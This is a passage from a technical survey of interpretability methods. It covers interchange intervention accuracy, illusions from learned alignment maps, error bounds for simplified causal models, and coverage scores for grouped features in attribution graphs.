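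Some newer methods need less supervision. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into regions without using labels, then selects the regions and local directions that match a variable. It scores slightly above DAS on continents (85.7% against 84.2% on Gemma, 81.6% against 81.1% on Llama), but its scores come from validation data and the DAS scores come from the benchmark, so these small gaps are weak evidence that it is better. On multiple-choice questions, it scores well below DAS (80.2% against 92.0% on Gemma). Muratore and Mathis take the target answers from the network's own output instead of running a full algorithm, and their method roughly matches DAS with the same amount of data and training.

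A low score can also come from using the wrong coordinates. *PLOT* (2026) looks for the carries inside recurrent networks that add four-bit binary numbers. For the same networks and variables, searching over the original neurons gives an IIA of 0.767, while searching over principal components (the directions of greatest variation) gives 0.900.

### Flexible maps can match untrained networks

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that IIA would become meaningless if researchers could use any coordinates at all to raise it. The paper's alignment maps start with a one-to-one recoding $\phi$ of a layer's state. The researcher recodes the base and source states, swaps some of the new coordinates, converts the result back with $\phi^{-1}$, and lets the network continue. DAS is the special case in which $\phi$ is a rotation or reflection.

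The theorem says that for any network and any algorithm, some $\phi$ gives a perfect match on swaps between inputs, if five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs give different states at every layer.
- At every layer, each output has some state that produces it.
- The order of the algorithm's steps fits the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

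A flexible map $\phi$ can work like a lookup table. Every state identifies its input, so $\phi$ can place the algorithm's variables in whichever coordinates the researcher plans to swap. After a swap, the coordinates are a mixture that usually matches no real input. $\phi^{-1}$ can send that mixture to any unused state, including one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The agreement then comes from the map and is not evidence that the network uses the algorithm's steps.

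Sutter, Minder and colleagues also show that maps like this can be learned in practice. On the equality task, linear maps score much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which could suggest that the comparisons are no longer stored separately there. With non-linear maps, the scores are near perfect in all layers. Even a network with random weights reaches over 80%.

They found the same with language models that must choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Non-linear maps reached near-perfect IIA on randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The largest of these models started to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored near 100% at every step, including step zero.

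The experiments go beyond the theorem in one way, since an untrained network doesn't solve the task. But they also show that real maps can't match every algorithm. One algorithm for the equality task first copies $x_1$ and then makes all the comparisons in a single step. Its IIA stayed around 50% with every type of map, probably because the non-linear map was too small.

There are several replies to this argument:

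It helps to fix the map in advance. If a supernode has a fixed list of members and its summary is a plain sum, nothing in the map is learned, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. Some of the problem returns if a researcher tries many groupings and keeps the one with the highest IIA.

One option is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, as one would hope. But it was sometimes higher than the accuracy, so linear maps may also add something the network lacks. They can miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, too.

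Testing on held-out inputs isn't strict enough if they are just a new random sample of the same kind as the training inputs. The misleading maps also scored well on such data, but the IIA was low when the test sentences used names that never appeared in training. Held-out inputs should therefore differ in content from the training inputs.

Researchers can limit the map's complexity or report it alongside the IIA. An IIA of 95% from a rotation is better evidence than the same score from an eight-layer network. But there is no agreed way to weigh accuracy against complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes (small models trained to read a property from activations) and never settled it.

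Another check is to run the whole search on an untrained copy of the network. If the copy scores 80%, a score of 85% on the trained network is weak evidence. This check takes more compute than the others, but it directly measures how much of the score the search can produce by itself.

### Can a linear swap activate an unused pathway?

Swapping even a single linear direction can give a misleading result. Suppose a layer's state has two coordinates, $u$ and $v$, and later layers respond only to $v$. On real inputs, $u$ is −1 or 1 depending on the subject of the sentence, and $v$ is always 0. A researcher swaps the component along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from a source at $(1, 0)$ into a base at $(-1, 0)$. The new state is $(0, 1)$, so later layers respond to a value of $v$ that never occurs on real inputs.

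The output changes because $v$ is now 1, although $v$ was 0 in both the base and the source. The difference in $u$ determined the size of the change, and the diagonal carried it over to $v$. The researcher might conclude that the network uses the diagonal to store the subject, but later layers never use the subject information at this point.

In a 2024 paper, Makelov and colleagues called such cases interpretability illusions. They argued that these swaps are unfaithful because they combine a direction that doesn't affect the output with a dormant one that real inputs don't activate. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can also have a part that doesn't affect later layers. Suppose the real states in the example are $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$. Swapping the component along the diagonal then turns the base state into exactly the source state, so nothing is wrong with the swap,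 even though half of the diagonal direction's squared length lies along $u$, which doesn't affect later layers.

The reply seems right that an ignored part isn't enough to prove an illusion. In this simple example, swapping $v$ alone distinguishes the genuine case from the illusory one. The swap changes the output in the genuine case, because $v$ differs between base and source, but has no effect in the illusory case, because $v$ is 0 in both.

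Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that the problem can occur without a dormant direction. They trained linear maps to make the subject's gender control whether the next verb is singular or plural, so that "The man next to the counter" leads to "is" and "The woman next to the counter" leads to "are". English has no such rule, but Pythia-1B has one direction that separates the genders and another that affects verb number, and a linear map can connect them.

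In the two-coordinate example, suppose $u$ is gender and the model chooses a plural verb when $v$ is positive. Both sentences have singular subjects, so let $v$ be −0.5 in both. Swapping the diagonal from the feminine sentence into the masculine one moves the state from $(-1, -0.5)$ to $(0, 0.5)$, and the verb becomes plural. Real sentences with plural subjects also have a positive $v$, so a check for unusual values of $v$ wouldn't detect the change.

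Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always join two such directions if the classes are far enough apart compared with their spread and no state lies too close to the point where the output switches. They have a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In their experiments, rotations alone had some effect but didn't align the features consistently. Adding a linear transformation of two coordinates was enough to align them consistently.

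They then used the same small extension on the benchmark's carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, where rotations had failed, and it aligned the variable well. But removing the two-dimensional subspace from layer 20 left the model's accuracy on addition at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% normally and 99.12% after removing random subspaces. About 45% of two-digit sums need a carry from the ones digit, so removing a real carry variable should have lowered accuracy far more. IIA alone would have made this result look like progress on an open problem.

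Ablation can miss a variable if other components take over, so this result alone isn't conclusive, but the pattern of outputs supports the same conclusion. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved states within the learned two-dimensional space, the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions lined up. They could also make the carry direction change answers by amounts other than 10, which no correct addition algorithm would do. Trying to fit a hypothesis known to be false is a good control for any learned map, because a method that can fit a false hypothesis can't be trusted on the real one.

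Swapping a whole supernode avoids this particular problem. Copying both $u$ and $v$ from the source at $(1, 0)$ gives $(1, 0)$, and the output stays the same. The risk arises when a researcher swaps only a learned direction within the group. Single features may carry the same risk. Sutter, Yao and colleagues speculate that a sparse autoencoder could combine two unrelated directions into one feature.

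### Different models for different inputs

An IIA of 70% could mean that the simpler model is right about most inputs, or that it is wrong about the mechanism and often gives the right answer anyway. Pîslar and colleagues try to separate these cases by using different simple models for different inputs.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ from 1 to 10, then used DAS to test seven models of what each layer stores. Each number can be swapped separately up to layer 4, but by layer 11 only the total can be swapped. In the layers between, partial sums such as $X + Y$ get intermediate scores, which suggests that the network has reached different stages of the calculation on different inputs.

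A combined causal model divides the inputs into subsets and assigns one simple model to each. For example, it might describe the network as adding $X$ and $Y$ first if $X$ is at most 3, and $Y$ and $Z$ first if $X$ is between 4 and 6. The remaining inputs go to a trivial model that stores only the final total. This model is always right because it doesn't describe any intermediate steps.

To choose the subsets, Pîslar and colleagues run swaps in both directions between every pair of inputs, for each simple model. They set a minimum IIA, such as 90%. For each model, a greedy search starts with the inputs that swap successfully with the most others and keeps adding inputs as long as the average IIA within the subset stays above the minimum. They assign the largest subset to its model and repeat the search on the remaining inputs.

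The strength of the hypothesis is the share of inputs that don't go to the trivial model. Strength and IIA trade off, because covering more inputs means including some on which the simple models fail. On a logic task with 64 inputs, single models covered at most about half of the inputs at an IIA of 100%, while one combination of two models covered 75% and another 88%. When the required IIA was lowered to 80%, every model covered all the inputs, so combining them made no difference. A combined model is therefore mainly useful when the required IIA is high.

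The coverage figures sound more impressive than they are, because the minimum applies only to swaps within a subset. If a single model covers half of the inputs, the minimum applies to only a quarter of the ordered input pairs. If two models cover 88% of the inputs in equal parts, it applies to about 39% of the pairs. The search also picks the subsets using the same swaps it scores, so the result needs a test on new inputs.

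*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds such a test. They look for subsets of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs swap successfully in both directions, then train a classifier to predict which subset a new input belongs to. In one task, Gemma-2-2B has to retrieve an item from a list of ten descriptions, and the hypothesis is that it stores the position of the right description. Only 24% of all pairs swap successfully in both directions. The hypothesis works well for the first three positions and the last one, but poorly for those in the middle. The IIA was 98% on new inputs selected by a classifier based on sparse autoencoder features.

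The subsets can also show what a partly successful variable stores. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to compute $(o_1 \text{ and } o_2) \text{ or } o_3$, where each $o$ is true half the time. One location appeared to store the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. The swaps succeeded between inputs that agreed on "$o_1$ and $o_2$" and mostly failed between inputs that didn't, which suggests that the location stores only $o_3$.

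The arithmetic supports this. If the location stores only $o_3$, a swap fails when $o_3$ is false in the source and the two inputs disagree on "$o_1$ and $o_2$". This happens with probability $0.5 \times 2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75$, or about 19%, so the expected IIA is 81%. A swap with no effect would score 53%. So a variable that leaves out two of the three inputs can score close to 80%, far above the baseline.

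High scores within a subset should also be compared with a baseline. In a test of the language variable for cities in Llama 3.1 8B, the overall IIA was only 14.3%, but Li and colleagues found subsets of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with an IIA of about 98%. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the answer, so a swap that did nothing would score just as well.

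## How can the error of a merged model be bounded?

A bound limits a merged model's error on a whole class of prompts and interventions, including ones nobody has tried, whereas an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) score covers only the swaps that a researcher ran. Several kinds of bound exist for simplified causal models, but they guarantee different things, and a useless grouped graph can satisfy some of them perfectly.

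### Worst cases and averages

Exact abstraction requires two routes to give the same result: intervening on the circuit and then summarising, or summarising the intervention and then running the grouped graph. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, relax this by measuring how far apart the two results are. They start with a distance $d$ between states of the simpler model and take the largest value over all prompts and allowed interventions:

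$$e_{\max} = \max_{x,\,i}\; d\big(\tau(L(x,i)),\; H(x,\omega(i))\big)$$

Here $L(x,i)$ is the state of the ungrouped circuit on prompt $x$ under intervention $i$, $H$ is the grouped graph, and the maps $\tau$ and $\omega$ summarise states and interventions, respectively. If $e_{\max}$ is at most $\alpha$, the grouped graph is an $\alpha$-approximate abstraction. When $\alpha = 0$, the abstraction is exact.

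The paper also defines versions that use probabilities. One averages the distance over prompts but still takes the worst intervention. Another gives the probability that the distance reaches some threshold $\beta$, for people who care only about serious errors. A third also averages over the ways to carry out a high-level intervention. The paper's example is setting a room to 70°F, which could in principle mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest. A heater with a fan almost never does that, so it makes sense to give this case very little weight.

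These choices matter a lot when errors are rare but large. Suppose a class contains 1,000 equally likely pairs of a prompt and an intervention, and the grouped graph is off by 0.02 on 990 of them and by 0.9 on the other ten.

| Measure | Value | What a bound on it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.9 | No pair in the class has a larger error |
| Mean | 0.029 | The average error is this small, if pairs come from the same distribution |
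| Share with an error of at least 0.5 | 1% | Serious errors are this rare, under the same condition |

The mean is excellent, but the ten failures may all involve the same supernode. In that case, an average over all supernodes is almost useless for predicting the effect of suppressing that one.

The maximum error is much harder to bound than the mean, because testing shows only that the maximum is at least as large as the worst error found so far. For the mean, if the distance lies between 0 and 1 and a researcher tests 1,000 randomly drawn pairs, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that the true value is at most 0.039 above the measured one.

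Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of distance to the researcher, since people care about different variables. In a neural network, distances between activations have the added problem that activations have no natural units. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's activation by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's function unchanged but makes every distance measured on that neuron 100 times larger.

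Asiaee tested how the scale of hidden units affects which ones are kept. The test multiplied the units in the last hidden layer of a small image classifier by random factors between 0.01 and 100, then selected half of them. Selecting by activation variance gave a set that overlapped with the original selection about as much as a random set would, while selecting by changes in the logits gave exactly the same set every time. It therefore seems safer to bound the error in the network's output than the error in its activations.

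Some groupings have an error that no choice of edges can remove. Beckers and colleagues give the example of grouping $X_1$ and $X_3$ in the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3$. This creates a loop between the group and $X_2$, so no grouped graph without loops can match the chain under every intervention. Only changing the groups can remove the error.

### The consistency error

Many predictions are probability distributions, such as a network's probabilities for the next token. A common way to compare two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the Jensen-Shannon distance. If $A$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$, then

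$$d_{JS}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, A)}$$

Suppose someone flips a fair coin to decide whether to draw an answer from the network or from the grouped graph, then shows you only the answer. The quantity under the root is the average information that the answer gives you about the coin flip. With base-2 logarithms, the distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same answer.

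Eigil Rischel used this distance in 2020 to define the interventional consistency error, which Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, develop further. It is the largest Jensen-Shannon distance between the results of the two routes:

$$e_{IC} = \max_{i,\,Y}\; d_{JS}\big(\tau(P_L(Y \mid i)),\; P_H(Y \mid \omega(i))\big)$$

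where $i$ is an intervention on some of the groups, $Y$ is a set of other groups, and $P_L$ and $P_H$ are the distributions in the detailed and the simpler model. Schooltink and Zennaro (2026), in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, keep the maximum but allow other distances, and they define a separate error for predictions without interventions.

This error can be misleading in a neural network, because the prompt and the intervention together determine every value. If a group's summary is 1.50 and the grouped graph predicts 1.51, each distribution puts all its probability on a single value. The two distributions don't overlap, so the Jensen-Shannon distance is 1, the same as for a prediction of 100. The distance therefore works better on next-token probabilities than on summaries with exact numerical values.

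The maximum also covers many cases. With the eight supernodes of the automatic Dallas grouping, there are 6,050 ways to pair a set of groups to change with a separate set to observe, before considering which values to set. Zennaro and colleagues suggest using fewer pairs, for example only each group and its direct parents. In a simulation of lung cancer, they chose abstractions by minimising a related error over different sets of pairs, then tested predictions about one intervention of interest. The abstraction chosen using every causal pair had prediction errors of 0.22 to 0.28. Those chosen using narrower sets had errors of 0.11 to 0.18, because minimising the error over fewer pairs required less compromise between interventions.

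### A perfect score for an empty model

A model can have a low consistency error because it predicts very little. In one of Zennaro and colleagues' examples, a laboratory considers replacing its model of smoking and lung cancer with a simpler one in which smoking affects a health index. The consistency error is about 0.385. If the laboratory instead used a model with only one state, the error would be exactly 0, because after any intervention the one-state model's prediction and the original model's translated result would both be that state with certainty.

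The same thing can happen less obviously in a grouped graph. Suppose an intervention makes a network answer "Austin", and the grouped graph merges "Austin" and "Houston" into "a city in Texas". The prediction "a city in Texas" is correct and the consistency error is 0, but nobody can tell from it which city the network will name.

To measure this, Zennaro and colleagues translate the simple model's prediction back into detailed states. If several detailed states share a summary, the translation gives them equal probability. In the example, "a city in Texas" becomes 50% Austin and 50% Houston, while the network's distribution is 100% Austin. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the two distributions is 0.56. Zennaro and colleagues call this error the interventional information loss.

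This measure is one of four that come from the same diagram. Let $\mu$ be the effect of an intervention in the detailed model and $\nu$ its effect in the simple model. Let $\alpha_X$ and $\alpha_Y$ summarise the intervention and the outcome, and let $\alpha_X^+$ and $\alpha_Y^+$ translate the summaries back. Each measure is the distance between two routes through the diagram, read from right to left.

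| Measure | First route | Second route |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency (IC) | $\alpha_Y\, \mu$ | $\nu\, \alpha_X$ |
| Interventional information loss (IIL) | $\mu$ | $\alpha_Y^+\, \nu\, \alpha_X$ |
| Interventional superresolution information loss (ISIL) | $\nu$ | $\alpha_Y\, \mu\, \alpha_X^+$ |
| Interventional superresolution consistency (ISC) | $\alpha_Y^+\, \nu$ | $\mu\, \alpha_X^+$ |

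The first two measures start from an intervention on the detailed model, and the last two start from one on the simple model. Zennaro and colleagues prove that IIL is never smaller than any of the others, so a small IIL guarantees that the other three are small. They also prove that ISIL is never larger than IC, so, like IC, it is 0 for the one-state model and can't replace IIL as a check.

Minimising one measure can make another worse. In a simulated health model, Zennaro and colleagues learned one abstraction by minimising IC and another by minimising IIL. They compared the probability of a health outcome in the two models, then replaced part of the detailed model with each abstraction to predict car accidents.

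| Prediction, with smoking set to 0 | Detailed model | Simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Health result, IC minimised | 0.607 | 0.600 |
| Health result, IIL minimised | 0.413 | 0.498 |
| Car accident, IC minimised | 0.679 | 0.256 |
| Car accident, IIL minimised | 0.679 | 0.427 |

The detailed model's figure for the health result changes because each abstraction defines that result differently. The most consistent abstraction agreed almost perfectly with the detailed model under its own definition but lost much of the information that the rest of the model needed. A grouped graph could fail in the same way if its supernodes predict each other well but discard information that other components use.

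A weak point of this approach is its equal probabilities, which Zennaro and colleagues admit may be physically meaningless. In a circuit, they would give weight to combinations of activations that never occur together. A researcher can get more realistic proportions by recording which member states actually produce each summary.

Even a perfectly consistent model can lead to the wrong choice of action. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) studies this for problems in which someone repeatedly chooses among interventions to get the highest reward. Suppose one intervention always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average reward, 0.5 compared with 0.4. If a simplified model relabels the reward of 0.5 as 0.1, it is still exactly consistent and keeps the rewards in the same order,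 but the second intervention now has the higher average.

They fix this with a second measure, the reward discrepancy, which is how far the relabelling moves the rewards. They also replace the Jensen-Shannon distance with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. An intervention's average rewards in the two models can then differ by at most the consistency error plus the reward discrepancy. In this example the bound is 0 + 0.4, and the first intervention's average changes by the full 0.4. Anyone who uses a grouped graph to choose the most effective intervention needs a bound of this second type.

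### When errors add up

A grouped graph is usually the last step in a chain. Researchers replace parts of the network with a transcoder, prune the resulting graph, and then merge what is left. Suppose these steps add distances of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.08. The distance between the network and the grouped graph is then at most 0.23, provided that four conditions hold:

- All three steps use the same distance, and it obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a direct route is never longer than a detour.
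- Each number compares a model with the one immediately before it.
- All three numbers cover the same prompts and matching interventions. Averages also have to use the same probabilities.
- Translating a result from one level to the next doesn't stretch distances.

The first condition rules out KL divergence, even though researchers often report it. Rischel and Weichwald show this in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* with a model of two air conditioners that affect a room's temperature. They remove the influence of one air conditioner, then that of the other. When both are at their highest setting, the two steps have KL divergences of 0.22 and 0.39, which add to 0.61, but the divergence between the first model and the last is 1.52.

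The original model gives a temperature above 1 a probability of 39%, while the final model gives it about 1%. (The paper prints 0.01%, which doesn't fit its own formulas.) Rischel and Weichwald prove that the total divergence can be arbitrarily large even when the divergence of each step is arbitrarily small. With the Jensen-Shannon distance, the same two steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the total is 0.37, below the limit of 0.42. These figures use natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms make every distance about 20% larger, so a researcher shouldn't add distances from papers that use different bases.

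The fourth condition matters when a researcher measures different steps at different levels. Beckers and colleagues prove that if a step changes the detailed model by at most $\alpha$, the error after summarising is at most $k\alpha$, where $k$ is the largest factor by which summarising increases the change. If the first two steps in the example are measured as distances between component states, and summarising triples those distances, the limit becomes $3 \times 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.53$. Jensen-Shannon distances never grow, because processing two distributions identically can't make them easier to tell apart. Wasserstein distances can grow if the processing moves values further apart. The simplest solution is to compare every model in the chain on the same final output.

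A total of 0.23 is still a fairly weak guarantee. With base-2 logarithms, it means the grouped graph's probability for any answer, including "Austin", is off by at most 27 percentage points.

The triangle inequality also gives a bound on the merging error itself. In the earlier notation, $N$ is the network's output, $C$ the ungrouped graph's prediction and $G$ the grouped graph's prediction, and

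$$\big|\,\text{mean } d(G,N) - \text{mean } d(C,N)\,\big| \;\le\; \text{mean } d(G,C)$$

If the last step adds an average distance of 0.08, merging can raise or lower the average error by at most 0.08, however accurate the ungrouped graph was. A researcher can calculate this limit from the two graphs alone, without running the network on each intervention.

Bounds on the share of large errors combine differently, because both the thresholds and the shares are added across steps. If each of three steps has an error of at least 0.1 in no more than 5% of cases, the total error is at least 0.3 in no more than 15% of cases.

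All of this applies to successive simplifications of a whole model, but Zennaro and colleagues point out that the errors of neighbouring parts within one model do not add in the same way. In the earlier example, the group's reader computes $y = 2a - b$ and the group's summary is the mean. An upstream component sets the members to $(2, 0)$, and the grouped graph correctly predicts a mean of 1. A separate test sets both members to 1, which also gives a mean of 1, and the grouped graph correctly predicts $y = 1$. Each link shows no error, but over the whole path the grouped graph predicts $y = 1$ when the true value is 4. Testing each group only against its direct parents saves a lot of work, but it doesn't limit the error over longer paths.

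### A certificate for IIA

Asiaee connects the distance bounds above to IIA, which counts matching answers, through a certificate, a guaranteed lower limit on IIA. The certificate is for networks in which some units have been replaced by constants or by linear functions of other units, but the argument works for any simpler model that predicts logits.

For a given swap, let $z_L$ be the original network's logits and $z_H$ the simpler model's. The margin $m$ is the gap between the network's highest logit and its second highest. Choose any positive number $\varepsilon$. The proof then has three steps:

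1. Suppose the margin is more than $2\varepsilon$ and the simpler model gets every logit right to within $\varepsilon$. The top answer can lose at most $\varepsilon$ and a rival can gain at most $\varepsilon$, so the top answer stays on top and the two models agree.
2. A mismatch therefore requires either a margin of at most $2\varepsilon$ or a logit that is off by more than $\varepsilon$. The probability of a mismatch is at most the sum of the probabilities of these two events.
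3. Let $M(2\varepsilon)$ be the probability of a margin that small, and let $D_2$ be the average, over swaps, of the summed squared differences between the two sets of logits. By Markov's inequality, the probability that some logit is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $D_2/\varepsilon^2$.

Together these give

$$\text{IIA} \;\ge\; 1 - M(2\varepsilon) - \frac{D_2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

For example, suppose $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 5% of swaps have a margin of 1 or less, so $M(1) = 0.05$. If $D_2 = 0.01$, IIA is guaranteed to be at least $1 - 0.05 - 0.04 = 0.91$. If $D_2 = 0.3$, the lower bound is $1 - 0.05 - 1.2 = -0.25$, which is uninformative because IIA can't be negative.

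The bound holds for every $\varepsilon$, so a researcher can choose the value that gives the strongest guarantee. A larger $\varepsilon$ allows larger logit errors but counts more swaps as having a small margin. If the margins are spread evenly between 0 and 20, which is consistent with $M(1) = 0.05$, the best $\varepsilon$ for $D_2 = 0.3$ is about 1.8, which raises the guarantee to 0.73. For $D_2 = 0.01$, the best $\varepsilon$ is about 0.58 and hardly changes the guarantee. If many margins are small, no choice of $\varepsilon$ helps, because even a tiny error can change the answer.

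**$D_2$ must be computed from the interventions that the certificate covers.** In the earlier case where $a$ and $b$ are equal on every input, the mean predicts $y = 2a - b$ perfectly, so $D_2$ is 0 on ordinary runs if $y$ adds directly to a logit. Setting $(a, b)$ to $(2, 0)$ gives a squared error of 9, which a certificate based on ordinary runs would not include.

If one intervention in a hundred is of this kind and the rest are exact, $D_2$ is 0.09. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this lowers the guarantee by 0.36, although only 1% of the answers can change. Markov's inequality is loose here because a few large errors dominate an average of squares.

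Asiaee also has an estimate of $D_2$ that takes less compute, which multiplies the variance of each replaced unit by the squared length of its outgoing weights. It is valid only if the activations vary in the same way during the swaps as they did during the variance measurement. The estimate also has to include interactions between units, since adding up their separate scores can make the certificate too optimistic.

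A more basic objection is that to measure $D_2$ on the right interventions, a researcher has to run both models on a sample of them, and the same runs give the IIA directly. The certificate then adds little beyond helping to show whether mismatches come from small margins or large logit errors. It would be more useful if $D_2$ could be reliably bounded without these runs.

One could try to derive a limit on the merged model's error from the network's weights, but limits of this kind grow very quickly with depth. Asiaee derives one for a related quantity, the error in a second-order estimate of how much replacing a unit harms performance. For ReLU networks, this limit contains the cube of the product of the largest factors by which each later layer can stretch a change. If ten later layers can each double a change, the product is 1,024 and its cube is about a billion. The result also assumes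 that the replacement doesn't switch any later unit on or off.

Language models raise a further difficulty because $D_2$ adds up squared errors over the whole vocabulary. If a simpler model overestimates all of 100,000 logits by 0.1, no answer or probability changes, but $D_2$ is 1,000. Subtracting the average error first would help. Including only the logits of plausible answers would also help, but the certificate would then cover only the choice among those answers.

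### When the inputs or interventions change

A bound on an average error may fail when the prompts change. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, try to prevent this by learning a summary that works for a range of input distributions. Exact abstraction, as they describe it, has to hold for only one distribution. A stricter version has to hold for every possible distribution, which nobody could check with finite data. Their version covers all distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the observed one.

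Their method looks for the summary with the smallest error in the worst of these cases:

$$\min_{\tau}\; \max_{\rho \in B_r(\hat\rho)}\; \text{mean over } i \text{ of } D\big(\tau(L_i(\rho)),\; H_{\omega(i)}(\rho)\big)$$

where $\hat\rho$ is the observed distribution of inputs to the two models, $B_r(\hat\rho)$ contains all distributions within distance $r$ of it, and $D$ compares the two predicted distributions. A larger $r$ protects against larger shifts, but usually at the cost of a worse fit to the observed data. Felekis and colleagues derive theoretical limits that help to choose $r$ from the amount of data.

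The formula takes the worst case over inputs but only an average over interventions, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the error on one rare intervention, or about the error if a researcher starts to use different interventions. Felekis and colleagues report that their method performed well in experiments where the map between interventions was wrong, but that is an empirical result and not part of the bound.

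A guarantee on IIA can still hold in weaker form after some changes in the distribution of interventions. If the new distribution makes no pair of a prompt and an intervention more than twice as likely as before, the probability of a mismatch can at most double, so a guaranteed IIA of 0.91 becomes 0.82. If 5% of the new interventions are of a kind that the old distribution never included and the rest are distributed as before, the guarantee is $0.95 \times 0.91$, or about 0.86, and it falls to zero if all of them are of a new kind.

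Asiaee ran a small test of such a shift on a trained image classifier. The method used images from only five of the ten classes to choose which units to replace, and the test used images from all ten. When the method used 2,000 images to choose, the reduced network's KL divergence from the original was 0.48 with units ranked by logit error and 0.60 with units ranked by variance. The logit-based ranking seems to transfer better, but this comparison doesn't bound the error under other shifts.

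Of the results in this section, Asiaee's come closest to the circuits that researchers want to merge. The interchange tests used small trained image-recognition networks, and the main results report the measured IIA and KL divergence rather than values of the certificate. Beckers and colleagues, and Rischel and Weichwald, prove general theorems and illustrate them with examples such as the weather and air conditioners. Zennaro and colleagues' experiments on information loss use simulated medical models.

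Felekis and colleagues' method would be hard to apply to a language model without changes. They assume that each variable has its own independent source of random noise, but all the components of a language model depend on the same prompt. The method also requires a distance between inputs, and there is no obvious way to define one for prompts.

The certificate is easier to adapt to supernodes, because it requires only predicted logits and a sample of interventions. But Ameisen and colleagues calculate merged edges as shares of a supernode's input, not in logits, so a researcher would first have to build a grouped graph whose edges predict how much each answer's logit changes.

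## Do coverage, clustering and labelling scores detect a bad merge?

Papers that group features into supernodes usually report scores that need no interventions, rather than a merging error. These scores measure things such as how much of the graph the groups cover, how similar a group's members are, or how well a label fits them. They detect some bad groups, but a grouped graph can score well on all of them and still predict the wrong effect of an intervention.

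### Coverage depends on which features are kept

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe an open-source library in which grouping takes two steps. A researcher first pins the nodes worth keeping, which places them in a smaller graph, and then groups the pinned nodes into supernodes. Two common scores measure how much of the computation the pinned nodes cover:

- **Replacement** is the share of the influence on the output that runs from the input tokens through pinned features all the way.
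- **Completeness** is the share of each node's input that comes from tokens or pinned features, averaged over nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output get more weight.

Both scores treat unpinned features as errors, along with whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

Suppose a graph has two features, $a$ and $b$. Tokens supply 80% of $a$'s input and 50% of $b$'s, and error nodes supply the rest. The output gets 50% of its input from $a$, 30% from $b$ and 20% from error nodes. If both features are pinned and the output node has a weight of 1, the scores are

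$$\text{replacement} = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.55$$

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.8}{0.5 + 0.3 + 1} = 0.75$$

Unpinning $b$ lowers the two scores to 0.40 and 0.60. But neither formula depends on whether $a$ and $b$ share a supernode. Recalculating the scores on the merged graph doesn't change them either, as long as the merged node's input is the average of its members' inputs, weighted by their influence. Tokens then supply about 69% of the merged node's input, and the merged node supplies 80% of the output's input, so the replacement score is still 0.55.

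On the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo's automatic grouping has a replacement score of 0.53 and a completeness score of 0.83, compared with 0.30 and 0.70 for the human annotation. The automatic grouping scores higher mostly because it has 458 pinned features, while the human one has 21. Putting all 458 features in a single supernode would leave both scores unchanged, but the graph would explain almost nothing.

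A post about an earlier version of the method, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, reports a direct test. Its author grouped the same 172 features for a prompt about Michael Jordan by concept, by activation similarity, and by layer. The coverage scores were nearly the same for all three groupings, and the post concludes that the scores mainly reflect which nodes are pinned.

The post also reports how much coverage falls on five prompts when only the grouped features are pinned. On average, replacement falls from 0.70 to 0.54 and completeness from 0.90 to 0.83. Transcoder errors and pruning already keep the unpinned graphs' scores below 1, and leaving features out causes the further drop, so neither loss comes from merging.

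Coverage scores also don't reflect the direction of an effect, because they normally use absolute edge weights. If one feature raises the logit for "Austin" by 3 and another lowers it by 3, both count as covered influence. Merging them into a node with no net effect wouldn't change the score.

These scores also do not closely follow reconstruction accuracy. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compares three types of sparse autoencoder on 300 conversations. The type with the highest coverage had a slightly higher error than one of the others when reconstructing single-token activations (0.167 compared with 0.162).

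Low coverage is still a useful warning. A replacement score of 0.30 means that 70% of the traced influence on the answer involves something outside the annotation, so predictions from the annotation alone could easily be wrong. But this error comes from pruning and replacement, and would occur even if the researcher merged nothing.

### How ADAG clusters neurons

Clustering metrics do depend on which components share a group. The most detailed example is ADAG, the method by Arora and colleagues that groups MLP neurons by their attribution profiles. For a neuron with activation $m$ on a given prompt, the profile consists of two lists,

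$$\text{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{Contrib}_j = m\, \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial m}$$
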